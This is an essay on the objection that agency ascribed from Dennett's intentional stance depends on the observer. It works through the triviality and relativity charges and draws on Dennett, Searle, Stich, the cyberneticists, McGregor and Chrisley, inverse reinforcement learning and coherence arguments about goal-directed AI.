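# The objection that agency ascribed from the intentional stance depends on the observer

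## What is it to treat something as an agent?

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system (a person, an animal, a machine) will do. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, credits it with beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished this method from two others, prediction from a thing's design and prediction from its physics. He later argued that to have beliefs and goals is to be a system whose behavior the method predicts well.

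Applied to agency, the intentional stance account says that a system is an agent when treating it as one usefully predicts its behaviour. Critics object that this makes agency depend on the observer. With enough ingenuity, an observer can fit some goal to any behaviour, even a stone's, so everything would count as an agent. How useful it is to treat something as an agent also seems to depend on what the observer already knows. Both objections concern agency ascriptions, meaning observers' claims that a system is an agent pursuing a goal, and Dennett anticipated versions of both.

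"Intentional" is a technical word here and does not mean "on purpose". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg does not. To take the intentional stance is to describe a system as having states that are about something, such as a belief about the cheese or a desire for it.

### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett's usual example is a chess-playing computer. Suppose its opponent has left a knight where the computer could capture it, and wants to know whether the computer will take it.

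To predict a chess computer's reply from the physical stance, its opponent would establish the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature, tracing the energy of the last keystroke through every component until the machine printed its move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would involve too many variables for anyone to do it in practice. People do take the physical stance toward computers when something has gone wrong. For example, someone who knows nothing about chess can predict that a machine full of flood water will not reply.

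In the design stance, one predicts what a machine will do from what its parts are for, without considering what they are made of. Someone who has the program can work out the machine's move by following the instructions by hand. One can describe the machine coarsely, as an assembly of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or more finely, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At each level, the prediction holds only while the parts work as designed.

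An opponent who can do neither of these things can still work out the best move from the rules, the aim of winning and the position on the board. If capturing the knight would lead to the machine losing its rook, the opponent predicts that the machine will leave the knight alone. This is the intentional stance. Its predictions are riskier than those of the design stance because they assume both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a weakness in the program is enough to make them wrong. They are often less specific too. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, concedes that the method may not single out one move. But it cuts a long list of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen with anything in their favour, which is a large gain for someone with no better method.

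A person can take all three stances toward the same chess computer without contradiction, using the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing its hardware. In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. He also judged that the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

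### The intentional strategy, step by step

Dennett also illustrates the procedure with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and a piece of cheese at the hole on the right.

The observer first decides to treat the mouse as ideally rational, which means assuming that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction. The observer lowers this standard only after noticing the mouse make mistakes. The observer has to assume some rationality, because a mouse that believed there was a cat on its left but could draw no conclusions from that belief might do anything.

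Next the observer works out what the mouse ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with believing the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Both holes are in plain view, so the observer credits the mouse with believing that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right. The number of floorboards is also in plain view, but it doesn't matter to the mouse, so the observer attributes no belief about it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which Dennett expects to consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by, and that he seems to see a snake.

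Next, the observer works out which desires the system ought to have. For people, Dennett starts from a familiar list (survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain and so on) and adds desires for whatever the person believes to be a means to these. In the mouse's case, the observer attributes desires to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. The observer then finds the act that serves these desires, given the mouse's beliefs, and predicts that the mouse will go right.

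This procedure depends heavily on judgments about what an agent "ought" to believe, want and do, as the philosopher Stephen Stich stresses in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). He points out that these judgments require a general theory of rationality, which Dennett himself regarded as being in its infancy. Until that theory is developed, observers have to fill the gaps with common sense. So two observers with different ideas of what is rational could apply the same strategy to the same animal and expect different things of it.

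The procedure is also circular. The observer needs to know the mouse's desires to tell which truths are relevant to it, and needs to know its beliefs to tell which further things it will want. A man who stands under a tree gives evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. Dennett accepted this circularity and named three things that constrain the attributions: the creature's demonstrable survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. These constraints are fairly firm for a mouse, but only the regularities in behaviour remain for an arbitrary physical object.

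Dennett also noticed that when a prediction fails, people first revise the beliefs or desires they ascribed. They suppose that the mouse had not seen the cat, or that it was unusually hungry, and they doubt that it is rational only much later. Some revision is sensible, but unlimited revision would make the method useless, because an observer who may change the beliefs and desires after every failure can interpret any system as rational, whatever it does.

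### Dennett's definition, and the lectern

In 1981, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". He holds that to be a believer is just to be such a system. On his view, to believe a particular thing is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

This definition does not directly restrict what is inside the system. Stich illustrates this with two robots from Dennett's earlier writings, both built to match a woman named Mary. Ruth has internal processes that model Mary's as closely as one likes. Sally gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them differently, and its delays and slips may not match Mary's. An observer can predict either robot's actions equally well by ascribing all of Mary's beliefs and desires to it, so the three are indistinguishable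 from the intentional stance.

Dennett's terms are "intentional system" and "believer". *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a commentary for AI safety researchers, applies the definition to the word "agent". It concludes that people should stop arguing about whether a system is an agent and instead discuss how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given the information they have.

This permissive definition covers some strange cases. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, which keep their shells shut while they "believe" there is danger about, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also reports an electrician's advice on protecting a water pump from lightning, which always "wants" the best way to the ground and sometimes gets "tricked" into taking a worse one. So he asks whether the definition excludes anything, and tests it on the lectern in the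 room where he is speaking. He supposes that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does, so the prediction comes true.

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the intentional stance gives the audience no new predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett chose the belief and desire he ascribed to it to fit. With people, animals and computers, the observer settles the beliefs and desires on some principle before knowing what the system will do, and often has no other workable way of finding out. Successful prediction is therefore not enough. The intentional stance must add something to what people can already predict from the physical stance, in the rough everyday form they apply to furniture.

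This condition does exclude the lectern, but whether something meets it depends on how well a predictor can do without the stance. Dennett saw at once that a being able to compute all of physics would gain nothing from the stance, even when predicting human beings. He answered in 1981 that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would succeed is a perfectly objective matter. His later paper *Real Patterns* connects the gain from the stance with the shortness of a description.

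### The thermostat

A thermostat is harder to classify than a lectern because it responds to its surroundings. From the intentional stance, we predict that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. Dennett counts it as an intentional system, though as degenerate a case as could still be interesting. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs (such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on) and fewer desires.

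Dennett then takes most of this back. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other instruments, so we can say at most that it "believes" some quantity is too high or too low. Dennett then imagines adding to the device. It gets a way of seeing whether the people in the room are shivering, and enough geographical information to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without reorganising it, and leaves fewer interpretations that fit its internal states. Eventually only one is left for practical purposes, and Dennett is then ready to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room,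 though he finds no point along the way at which real belief begins.

The simple thermostat is a problem for the test of added predictive power, which excluded the lectern. Dennett describes the intentional reading of the thermostat as a crutch for people of limited mechanical aptitude, since an engineer can understand the device completely without it. The stance therefore adds predictive power for the householder but not for the engineer.

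In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett adds the condition that an explanation by wants and beliefs must unite episodes that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory cues, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those episodes. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat fails this condition for the householder as well as the engineer, because one mechanism accounts for every closing of the switch. However, Bennett too mentions the observer's interests when he explains what the unifying description is good for.

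Whether a thermostat or a chess computer is conscious is a separate question. Dennett meant the term "intentional system" to be neutral about consciousness, material composition and moral standing, and he thought it much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious. In 1971 he also left open whether such systems really have beliefs, since one could call the ascribed states "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. By 1981 he called these systems believers in the full sense. Neither version requires the machine to have experiences, and the objection about observers concerns only the ascription of goals and beliefs.

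### A walker in a corridor

Finding out whether every behaviour fits some goal requires exact definitions of "behaviour" and "goal". Decision theory and computer science have three terms for this, which a very small example is enough to define.

A walker moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. At each time step, it receives one input, the number of the cell it is in, and produces one output, a move left or right. A move into an end wall leaves it in place. Between time steps, somebody may put it in another cell.

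A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of a system's inputs and outputs. Suppose an observer watches three steps and writes down:

(2, right), (3, right), (3, right)

The walker began in the middle cell, moved to the right-hand cell, and then pushed twice against the wall.

A *policy* specifies what a system would do after every possible history, where a history is all the inputs and outputs up to and including the current input. Under policy A, the walker always steps right, while under policy B it steps right in cells 2 and 3 but left in cell 1. Both policies produce the recorded trajectory, because the walker was never in cell 1. The walker would behave differently under the two policies only if somebody put it in cell 1.

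The record leaves many other choices undetermined besides this one. There are 3 possible histories before the first output, 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 before the second, and 18 × 2 × 3 = 108 before the third, for a total of 129. The trajectory shows the output for only three of these histories. Either output is possible for each of the other 126, so 2¹²⁶ policies, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷, agree with what the observer saw.

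A *utility function* is a numerical score over outcomes or histories, which an observer uses to represent a goal. Here, each cell's score is its own number, and the utility is the sum of the scores of the cells where the walker stands after each of its three outputs. The recorded trajectory scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, the maximum from the middle cell. Starting from cell 1, policy A scores 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, again the maximum, while policy B keeps the walker against the left wall and scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

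In the intentional strategy, the utility function stands in for the walker's desires, the cell number for its beliefs, and the assumption that it maximises the score for its rationality. The walker need not contain these numbers, just as Sally need not contain a copy of Mary's thoughts. But policy A maximises this utility function from every cell and policy B does not, and an observer who has seen only three steps cannot tell them apart. An observer who concludes from those steps that the walker is trying to get as far right as it can is making a claim about what it would do in a cell where nobody has seen it.

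## What does it mean to say that agency depends on the observer?

A claim about what the walker would do in cell 1 may be wrong, but its truth does not depend on who makes it, since anybody can put the walker there and see which way it steps. But critics of the intentional stance claim, for two different reasons, that even an observer who knew the walker's whole policy would have some freedom in deciding whether to call it an agent.

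The objection can take two forms. The *triviality charge* is that every behaviour fits some goal, so calling a system an agent rules nothing out. The *relativity charge* is that whether a system is an agent varies with the observer's knowledge, powers or interests. Critics often make both charges together, but either can hold without the other.

### Trivial without being relative, and relative without being trivial

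Suppose someone defines an agent as anything whose behaviour fits at least one goal, however odd, and suppose every behaviour fits some goal, which needs its own proof. Then the lectern, the thermostat and Dennett are all agents, so the definition is useless and the triviality charge holds. But the relativity charge fails, because the definition is objective and the householder and the engineer get the same answer whenever they apply it.

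Suppose a system is an agent for a given observer if the intentional stance lets that observer predict it better than they otherwise could. This definition escapes the triviality charge because it excludes some things, such as the lectern, which is an agent for nobody. But the relativity charge holds, because the thermostat is an agent for the householder and not for the engineer.

Taken strictly, the two charges cannot both be true of the same definition. If everything is an agent for everyone, observers can disagree only about which goal to ascribe. The lectern's behaviour fits a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to hold down the carpet equally well. If observers can choose between these only by taste, the choice of goal depends on the observer, even though the lectern's status as an agent does not.

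The charges also need different answers. Rebutting the triviality charge requires producing a system that the definition excludes. Rebutting the relativity charge requires showing that any two observers who apply the definition correctly would agree, regardless of how much each knows. Answering one charge can strengthen the other. Dennett answered the triviality charge by requiring added predictive power, which excluded the lectern but strengthened the relativity charge.

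### Taylor against the cyberneticists

Both charges are older than Dennett's account. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a respectable scientific concept for machines as well as animals. They proposed to examine an object only through its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

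Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and called it active if the object itself supplies the energy. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a roulette wheel, a clock and a gun do not. The roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless, the clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, and the gun can be fired at random.

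Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague and that their definition was largely meaningless as a practical test. They kept the concept because people know what purpose is from their own voluntary acts. Someone who decides to take a drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth but doesn't choose the muscle contractions that get it there. They considered this a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That may be right about people, but it gives an observer no way to tell which machines have purposes.

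Their wording also changes between the two definitions. They define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that *may be* interpreted as directed to a goal, but purposeless behaviour as behaviour that *is not* so interpreted. If a possible interpretation is enough, the definition is open to the triviality charge, because such an interpretation may always be possible. If somebody must actually interpret the behaviour that way, the definition is open to the relativity charge, because a torpedo that nobody has thought about would have no purpose.

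Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observed that a static object would show "behaviour" as long as the things around it were moving. He also found no technical meaning for "correlation" in the 1943 paper, so he took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If that is all it means, the final condition is very easy to meet. For example, a stone that has rolled to the foot of a hill stands in a definite spatial relationship to the hill.

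Taylor later said that one of his difficulties was picking out the goal of any inanimate behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When the torpedo strikes a ship, for example, it also arrives at a definite distance from the harbour and a definite height above the sea bed. We call the ship its goal, and it is hard to ignore that its builders wanted it to hit ships. A defender can answer that signals from the ship steer the torpedo and signals from the harbour do not. This is a good answer, but it identifies the goal by what causes the torpedo's movements, rather than by how they "may be interpreted".

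Taylor credited C. A. Mace with raising the problem in 1935 by arguing that one could plausibly select any actual outcome of a process as its goal. This is close to the present triviality charge.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some irritation that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their original paper. They also changed their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass or a weighted roulette, as Nahas (2025) points out in *Organisms as Agents*. In 1943, they had required that the object supply its own energy, which excluded anything merely moved by outside forces. Without that requirement, the stone rolling down the hill is harder to exclude, so on this point the reply made their position more vulnerable to the triviality charge.

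Nahas also objects to the cybernetic account because an artefact such as a knife has a purpose only if somebody made it or uses it for something. Purposes cannot all come from somebody else in this way, because somebody must have purposes of their own. On this view, an account of agency should not start with machines, however well the cybernetic definition fits them.

### Searle's lawn and Searle's wall

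The philosopher John Searle made a similar distinction for mental states in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). When a man says that he is thirsty, he ascribes to himself a state that he really has, regardless of what anyone else thinks. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. When the man says that his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it behaves in some ways as if it were. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and says that it is not a kind of intentionality.

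Searle uses the triviality charge to defend this distinction. He argues that anyone who rejects it must say that everything has a mind, because we can describe anything as if it had one. For example, water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to get to the bottom and cleverly picking the easiest route. Since it is absurd to credit the water with a mind, Searle concludes that something can behave as if it had goals without having them.

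In his best-known example, Searle claimed that, on the standard textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. A program specifies a sequence of states. The molecules in a wall are constantly moving, so the wall passes through an enormous number of physical states. An observer can pair the program's first state with the wall's state at one moment, the second with its state at the next, and so on. Under this pairing, the wall's history counts as a run of WordStar, and by the same method a big enough wall would be running every program.

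The pairing reproduces only what WordStar did on one run, and implies nothing about what the wall would have done if somebody had pressed different keys. In terms of the corridor example, the observer has matched a trajectory but not a policy. Searle accepted something like this criticism. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall if it required causal relations between the states and the right response to different inputs.

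But Searle denied that this solved the deeper problem. Nothing in physics, he argued, makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, so a physical process counts as computation only because someone assigns symbols to its states. So he more or less gave up the triviality charge against computation and kept the relativity charge. He also held that statements about observer-dependent things can be objectively true.

Searle's distinction gives a firm answer about agency in some cases. People have goals intrinsically, so an observer would be wrong to deny those goals even if mentioning them served no purpose. A thermostat has only as-if goals, however useful it is to mention them. Searle explained this difference by consciousness and the causal powers of brains. But his distinction gives an observer no way to classify an unfamiliar system from its behaviour, since systems with intrinsic goals and systems with as-if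 goals may behave in the same way.

### Stich's complaint

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett wrote that the success of the intentional stance is "settled pragmatically", without reference to whether the object really has beliefs. Stich complains that people ordinarily think of a belief as something inside the believer that helps to cause their actions. Whether the stance is useful, by contrast, depends on who is using it.

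Dennett counted predictable behaviour as enough for having beliefs, whatever is going on inside the brain, because he wanted to protect moral responsibility. People hold each other responsible only because they take each other to have beliefs and intentions. If having a belief required a particular arrangement in the brain, neuroscientists might discover that nobody has that arrangement, and then there would be no moral agents. On Dennett's account, they could discover that there are no moral agents only in a science-fiction scenario.

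Dennett imagined discovering that some "people" were organic puppets under the remote control of Martians, and he conceded that this would upset what we believed about them. Stich replies that on Dennett's own account the discovery should upset none of those beliefs, because the puppets' behaviour is exactly as predictable from the intentional stance as it was before. Since Dennett agrees that the discovery would matter, the notion of belief that matters morally cannot be the one he has defined.

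The puppet example counts strongly against the claim that useful prediction is *sufficient* for being a believer, but it does not show that the facts about believers depend on who is looking. Everybody may find the intentional stance equally useful with the puppet, and on Stich's view everybody would be equally mistaken.

Stich's own account also leaves a role for the observer. He takes beliefs to be functional states that help to cause behaviour, so whether a creature has any is a question for science. But to say *what* a creature believes, on his view, is to say that its state resembles one that would lead the speaker to assert the same sentence. How close the resemblance must be depends on the purposes of the conversation. Stich jokingly calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after Protagoras, who held that man is the measure of all things. It explains why people find it difficult to ascribe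 beliefs to exotic creatures, whose inferences are too unlike their own. Presumably a speaker with different habits of inference would find different creatures difficult. On Stich's account, then, the inner states exist independently of the observer, though how they are described depends partly on who is describing them.

### The Martian argument

The objection that agency depends on the observer is clearest when the observer is much more capable than a human. Dennett imagined Martians who find us as simple as an engineer finds a thermostat. They know the position of every particle and can calculate what it will do next.

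1. A system is an agent for an observer only if the intentional stance lets that observer predict the system better than they could without it.
2. The Martian can predict everything human beings do from the physical stance, as well as anyone could predict it.
3. So the intentional stance does not improve the Martian's predictions of human beings.
4. So human beings are not agents for the Martian.
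5. Human beings are agents for one another, because they cannot predict each other nearly as well without the stance.
6. So whether human beings are agents depends on the observer.

Premise 1 is the condition that excluded the lectern, with the observer made explicit. Premise 2 assumes powers that nothing real possesses, but the argument requires only that such an observer be possible. The triviality charge is that everything counts as an agent, whereas the conclusion here is that nothing whose physics the Martian had worked out would count as an agent for the Martian.

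Dennett replies in *True Believers* by imagining a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks the caller whether he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevented a collision. The Earthling knows nothing of the junction and still gets the answer right. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who lacked the intentional strategy.

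Dennett concludes that a Martian who used only physics would miss something that is really there. In another of his examples, set on Wall Street, the Martians predict every finger movement and vibration of the vocal cords with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, even by a different broker, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who did not see this would have missed a real pattern. Dennett adds that beings who observe, theorise and communicate cannot very well avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves.

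This reply changes premise 1. The behaviour only has to contain a pattern that anyone who adopted the stance would pick out, and the observer need not gain anything from adopting it. Step 4 then no longer follows, because the Martian can agree that human beings are agents even though it has no use for the fact, much as a person with perfect eyesight can agree that a pair of glasses works.

But the contest is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley, in a 2020 paper on the intentional stance, point out that a Martian confined to step-by-step calculation would find much simpler predictions just as magical. Suppose a rock begins to roll down a rugged slope with a line painted across the middle. An Earthling sees nothing for the rock to get stuck on and predicts that it will cross the line. The Martian calculates every bounce, gets the same result, and cannot see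 how the Earthling managed without knowing the rock's shape. Nobody thinks this makes the rock a believer. The prediction seems magical because the Martian is forbidden to reason from where the rock will end up. If the Martian may reason that way, it needs some further reason to treat Mr Gardner differently from a rock.

### The ultra-scientist and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley also object that Dennett's account is circular, because it explains the intentional stance in terms of belief and desire, then explains what a believer is in terms of the intentional stance. They try to avoid the circle by describing a situation in purely physical terms and asking whether it would lead someone to reason as if there were beliefs and goals in it. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physics but has no notion of minds.

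The ultra-scientist differs from an ordinary person in how she responds to the usual test of whether a child understands false belief. In the test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a different box. Young children tend to expect Sally to look where the marble is now. The ultra-scientist does not even make this mistake, because "look for" means nothing to her. If asked instead which box the Sally object will move towards, she says she has not observed enough such objects to know.

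Someone gives the ultra-scientist a blob, one centimetre across, of a kind she has never encountered. In each trial, a ball bearing rolls down a rugged surface and drops through one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart. The blob starts from a fixed place on the floor below, which a line divides into two halves. The ball takes at most five seconds to fall. The trial ends after six seconds, and she learns which chute the ball came through and when, along with the blob's final position and top speed. She finds that in more than 90% of trials the blob is directly under the chute the ball comes through within five seconds, and that it never exceeds a certain speed.

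She has no record of where the blob was on the way, but McGregor and Chrisley argue that she can still predict which side of the line it will be on after three seconds. She can use what they call temporal interpolation, working out the middle of the journey from its beginning, its end and a limit on speed. Suppose the blob moves at most two centimetres a second and the line runs midway between the chutes, five centimetres from each. If the blob will be under the left chute at the fifth second, it can be no more than four centimetres from that chute at the third, so it must already be on the left side of the line.

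The reasoning still works when the regularities are imperfect. Suppose the ball's release settings point left in half the trials and right in the other half, the ball goes where its settings point 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90% of the time. The blob can move against the settings only if it misses the ball or the ball departs from its settings, which together happen in at most 11% of trials (10% + 1%). Even if all these failures occurred in trials with left settings, they would make up only 22% of that half. So when the settings point left, the blob goes left at least 78% of the time. She can calculate this without knowing how the blob works.

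She could in principle predict where the blob goes from the release settings alone. But the surface is so rugged that the settings that send the ball left form a long list with no visible pattern, and it is far simpler to predict that the blob will end up where the ball does. Her reasoning now includes something like a goal but nothing like a belief, since a force resembling magnetism might draw the blob towards the ball. An observer who reasoned only this way would expect Sally to go to the box that holds the marble now.

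To introduce a belief, McGregor and Chrisley add a change that the blob cannot detect. The ball starts with settings that normally bring it out of chute 1. The box around the surface then closes, and the ultra-scientist switches on a magnetic field inside it that diverts the ball to chute 2. The box is lined with lead and hangs from a few cables in a vacuum, so the field probably has no effect outside it. According to her physics, influences do not jump across space, so anything that affects the blob must cross the boundary around it.

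The blob's movement, or the probability of each possible movement, depends only on its state when the field comes on and whatever crosses its boundary afterwards. The field changes neither, so the blob should move exactly as it would have without the field, towards chute 1, even though the ball will come out of chute 2. The ultra-scientist uses trials in which the blob usually went to the right place to predict, correctly, that this time it will go to the wrong one.

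She has predicted the blob by asking what would bring it under the ball in a world where nobody had switched on the field. For McGregor and Chrisley, that imagined world is the blob's belief, and being under the ball is its goal. More generally, a system's belief is the most typical state of affairs compatible with what has reached it through its boundary. The system then acts in ways that would achieve its goal if its belief were true, which is the rule Dennett's observer applied to the mouse.

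This argument removes one kind of dependence on the observer. The ultra-scientist has no human habit of seeing minds everywhere, and she arrives at the same form of reasoning from speeds, distances and barriers. Two of McGregor and Chrisley's three conditions are also physical facts that the Martian could confirm. The system must tend to bring about a certain outcome, and an event must be able to prevent that outcome without affecting the system's behaviour in the meantime. Even the blob's apparent cleverness is a fact about the blob, because once the box has closed, the blob can reach the right chute in ordinary trials only if it has somehow extracted the answer from the first part of the ball's motion.

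The remaining condition is that working back from the outcome must be "the most practical way" to predict the behaviour, and what is practical depends on the predictor. McGregor and Chrisley say that if the release settings had followed an obvious pattern, they would not have needed to mention where the ball ends up. A Martian who saw an obvious pattern in the long list of settings would not need to mention it either. They leave the relation between a theorist's limits and the systems that seem to have minds for later research. They also describe the ultra-scientist as someone who believes and infers, and they decline to say whether the blob really has beliefs or goals. So the objection that agency is relative to the observer still applies, but it now rests on differences in what observers can calculate rather than on human intuitions about minds.

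The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Suppose a stone rolls down a slope every morning and stops on a doormat at the bottom. A neighbour who cannot calculate its bounces uses its starting point and end point to predict where it will be halfway down. One morning somebody moves the mat while the stone is rolling, and the stone stops where the mat used to be. It behaved as if it wanted to be on the mat and believed that the mat was still there. The stone appears to meet all three conditions, which McGregor and Chrisley offer as sufficient for this kind of explanation.

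They would not want the stone to count as an agent, since they say that an observer can predict a rolling rock's path from where it will end up without ascribing anything like a mind to it. The obvious way to exclude the stone is to say that the mat is irrelevant, because "the stone ends up at the bottom" predicts its path just as well. The blob's path, by contrast, changes from trial to trial with where the ball is going to fall. An observer could confirm this difference by moving the mat before releasing the stone, but none of the three conditions requires the observer to do so.

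## Can every behaviour be explained by some goal?

The stone and the doormat show how easily an odd goal can fit what a system does. The triviality charge is the stronger claim that some goal fits *every* behaviour. This is true if an observer may use any utility function, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The fitted utility function

Take any system whose policy prescribes exactly one output after every history. Call the record of all its inputs and outputs, from the first step to the last, a complete history, and score each complete history *h* as follows:

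U(*h*) = 1 if every output in *h* is the one the policy prescribes, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

An observer can make a *fitted utility function*, U, by copying a system's policy. As long as the system follows that policy, its history scores 1 under U, whatever inputs arrive. No policy can score more than 1, so the system's own policy is optimal. The observer can therefore describe the system as a perfectly rational agent whose goal is to have a history that scores 1.

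If every input has some chance of arriving at every step, a rival policy does worse whenever it would give a different output at some point the system could reach. There is some chance that events reach that point, and the rival then scores 0, so its average score is below 1. Two policies can tie only if they differ solely in what they would do after outputs that neither ever produces.

For a system that sometimes chooses at random, the observer can assign a score of 1 to every history that contains only outputs that its policy allows. The system again always scores 1. But a system that never randomises and always picks the same allowed output also scores 1, so the random policy is only one of several optimal policies.

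### A box with two lights

Suppose a box detects a red or green light, presses its left or right button, and then stops. It has four possible histories and four possible policies. Each row of the table gives the utility function fitted to one policy.

| Policy | red, left | red, right | green, left | green, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
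| Left on red, right on green | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right on red, left on green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the light is red half the time and all four policies are scored with the third row, "left on red, right on green" averages 1, the two policies that ignore the light average 1/2, and the reversed policy averages 0. If the light were never green, "always left" would also average 1, because it differs from "left on red, right on green" only when the light is green.

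All four of these utility functions have a natural reading, but only because the box does so little. The box that always presses left wants the left button pressed, and the box in the third row wants its button to match the light. If the box saw a light and pressed a button three times in a row, its policy would have to cover 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 histories, and there would be 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, policies. Someone could choose one of them by tossing a coin 42 times. The fitted utility function would then be a copy of the results, and we could describe the box's goal only as pressing the buttons that the tosses picked.

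An observer also has to know a system's whole policy before fitting a utility function to it, and, as with the walker in the corridor, a single run doesn't reveal that policy. A goal that an observer can find only after learning everything the system would do doesn't explain much, which is also the problem with ascribing a goal to Dennett's lectern.

### A reward of zero

Machine learning researchers met a similar problem when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover a system's reward function, which scores the states the system passes through, from its optimal behaviour. They hoped this would help machines learn skills from experts and scientists find out what a natural system is optimising.

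Ng and Russell began by describing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the function that gives zero reward everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total and so all of them are optimal. In the box example, replacing every number in the table with 0 makes all four policies tie. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, treats the zero reward as one of the silly solutions that inverse reinforcement learning has to avoid.

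The zero reward is useless because it fits every policy and so predicts nothing. The fitted utility function is also useless, since it singles out one policy only by repeating it. Ng and Russell dealt with the problem by using optimisation to find a reward that clearly separates the observed policy from its rivals. This rules out the zero reward, but it would not rule out a fitted utility function if the observer could score whole histories, because that function separates a policy from its rivals very well.

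Both constructions also assume that the system is perfectly rational. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later showed that even more goals fit its behaviour if the observer drops this assumption.

### Shah on coherence arguments

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the fitted utility function in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent will lose out by its own standards unless it maximises some utility function. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny each time to swap their fruit for one they prefer. After three swaps they have the fruit they started with and three pennies fewer. Some people took such arguments to show that advanced AI systems would pursue goals.

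*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's reply as an argument with two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

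AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) applies Shah's point to a single trajectory. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent's utility function could rank that history above all others. A related AI Impacts post gives the example of an airline passenger who flies out and back and, like the fruit trader, ends up where they started with less money. The airline has not exploited the passenger if they wanted the trip. Likewise, a creature that only twitches may value the whole sequence of twitches.

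Dennett's critics and Shah both start from the mathematical fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The critics use it to argue that calling something an agent is empty. Shah takes for granted that only some behaviour is goal-directed, and infers that being goal-directed must involve more than maximising some utility function. The fact therefore undermines a definition of agency only if the definition requires nothing more than a fit between behaviour and some utility function.

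### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

Dennett's intentional strategy attributes beliefs as well as goals, but the fitted utility function needs no particular beliefs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a framework in which the observer chooses both the beliefs and the goals. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, not just one trajectory, and ask which choices would make that policy rational.

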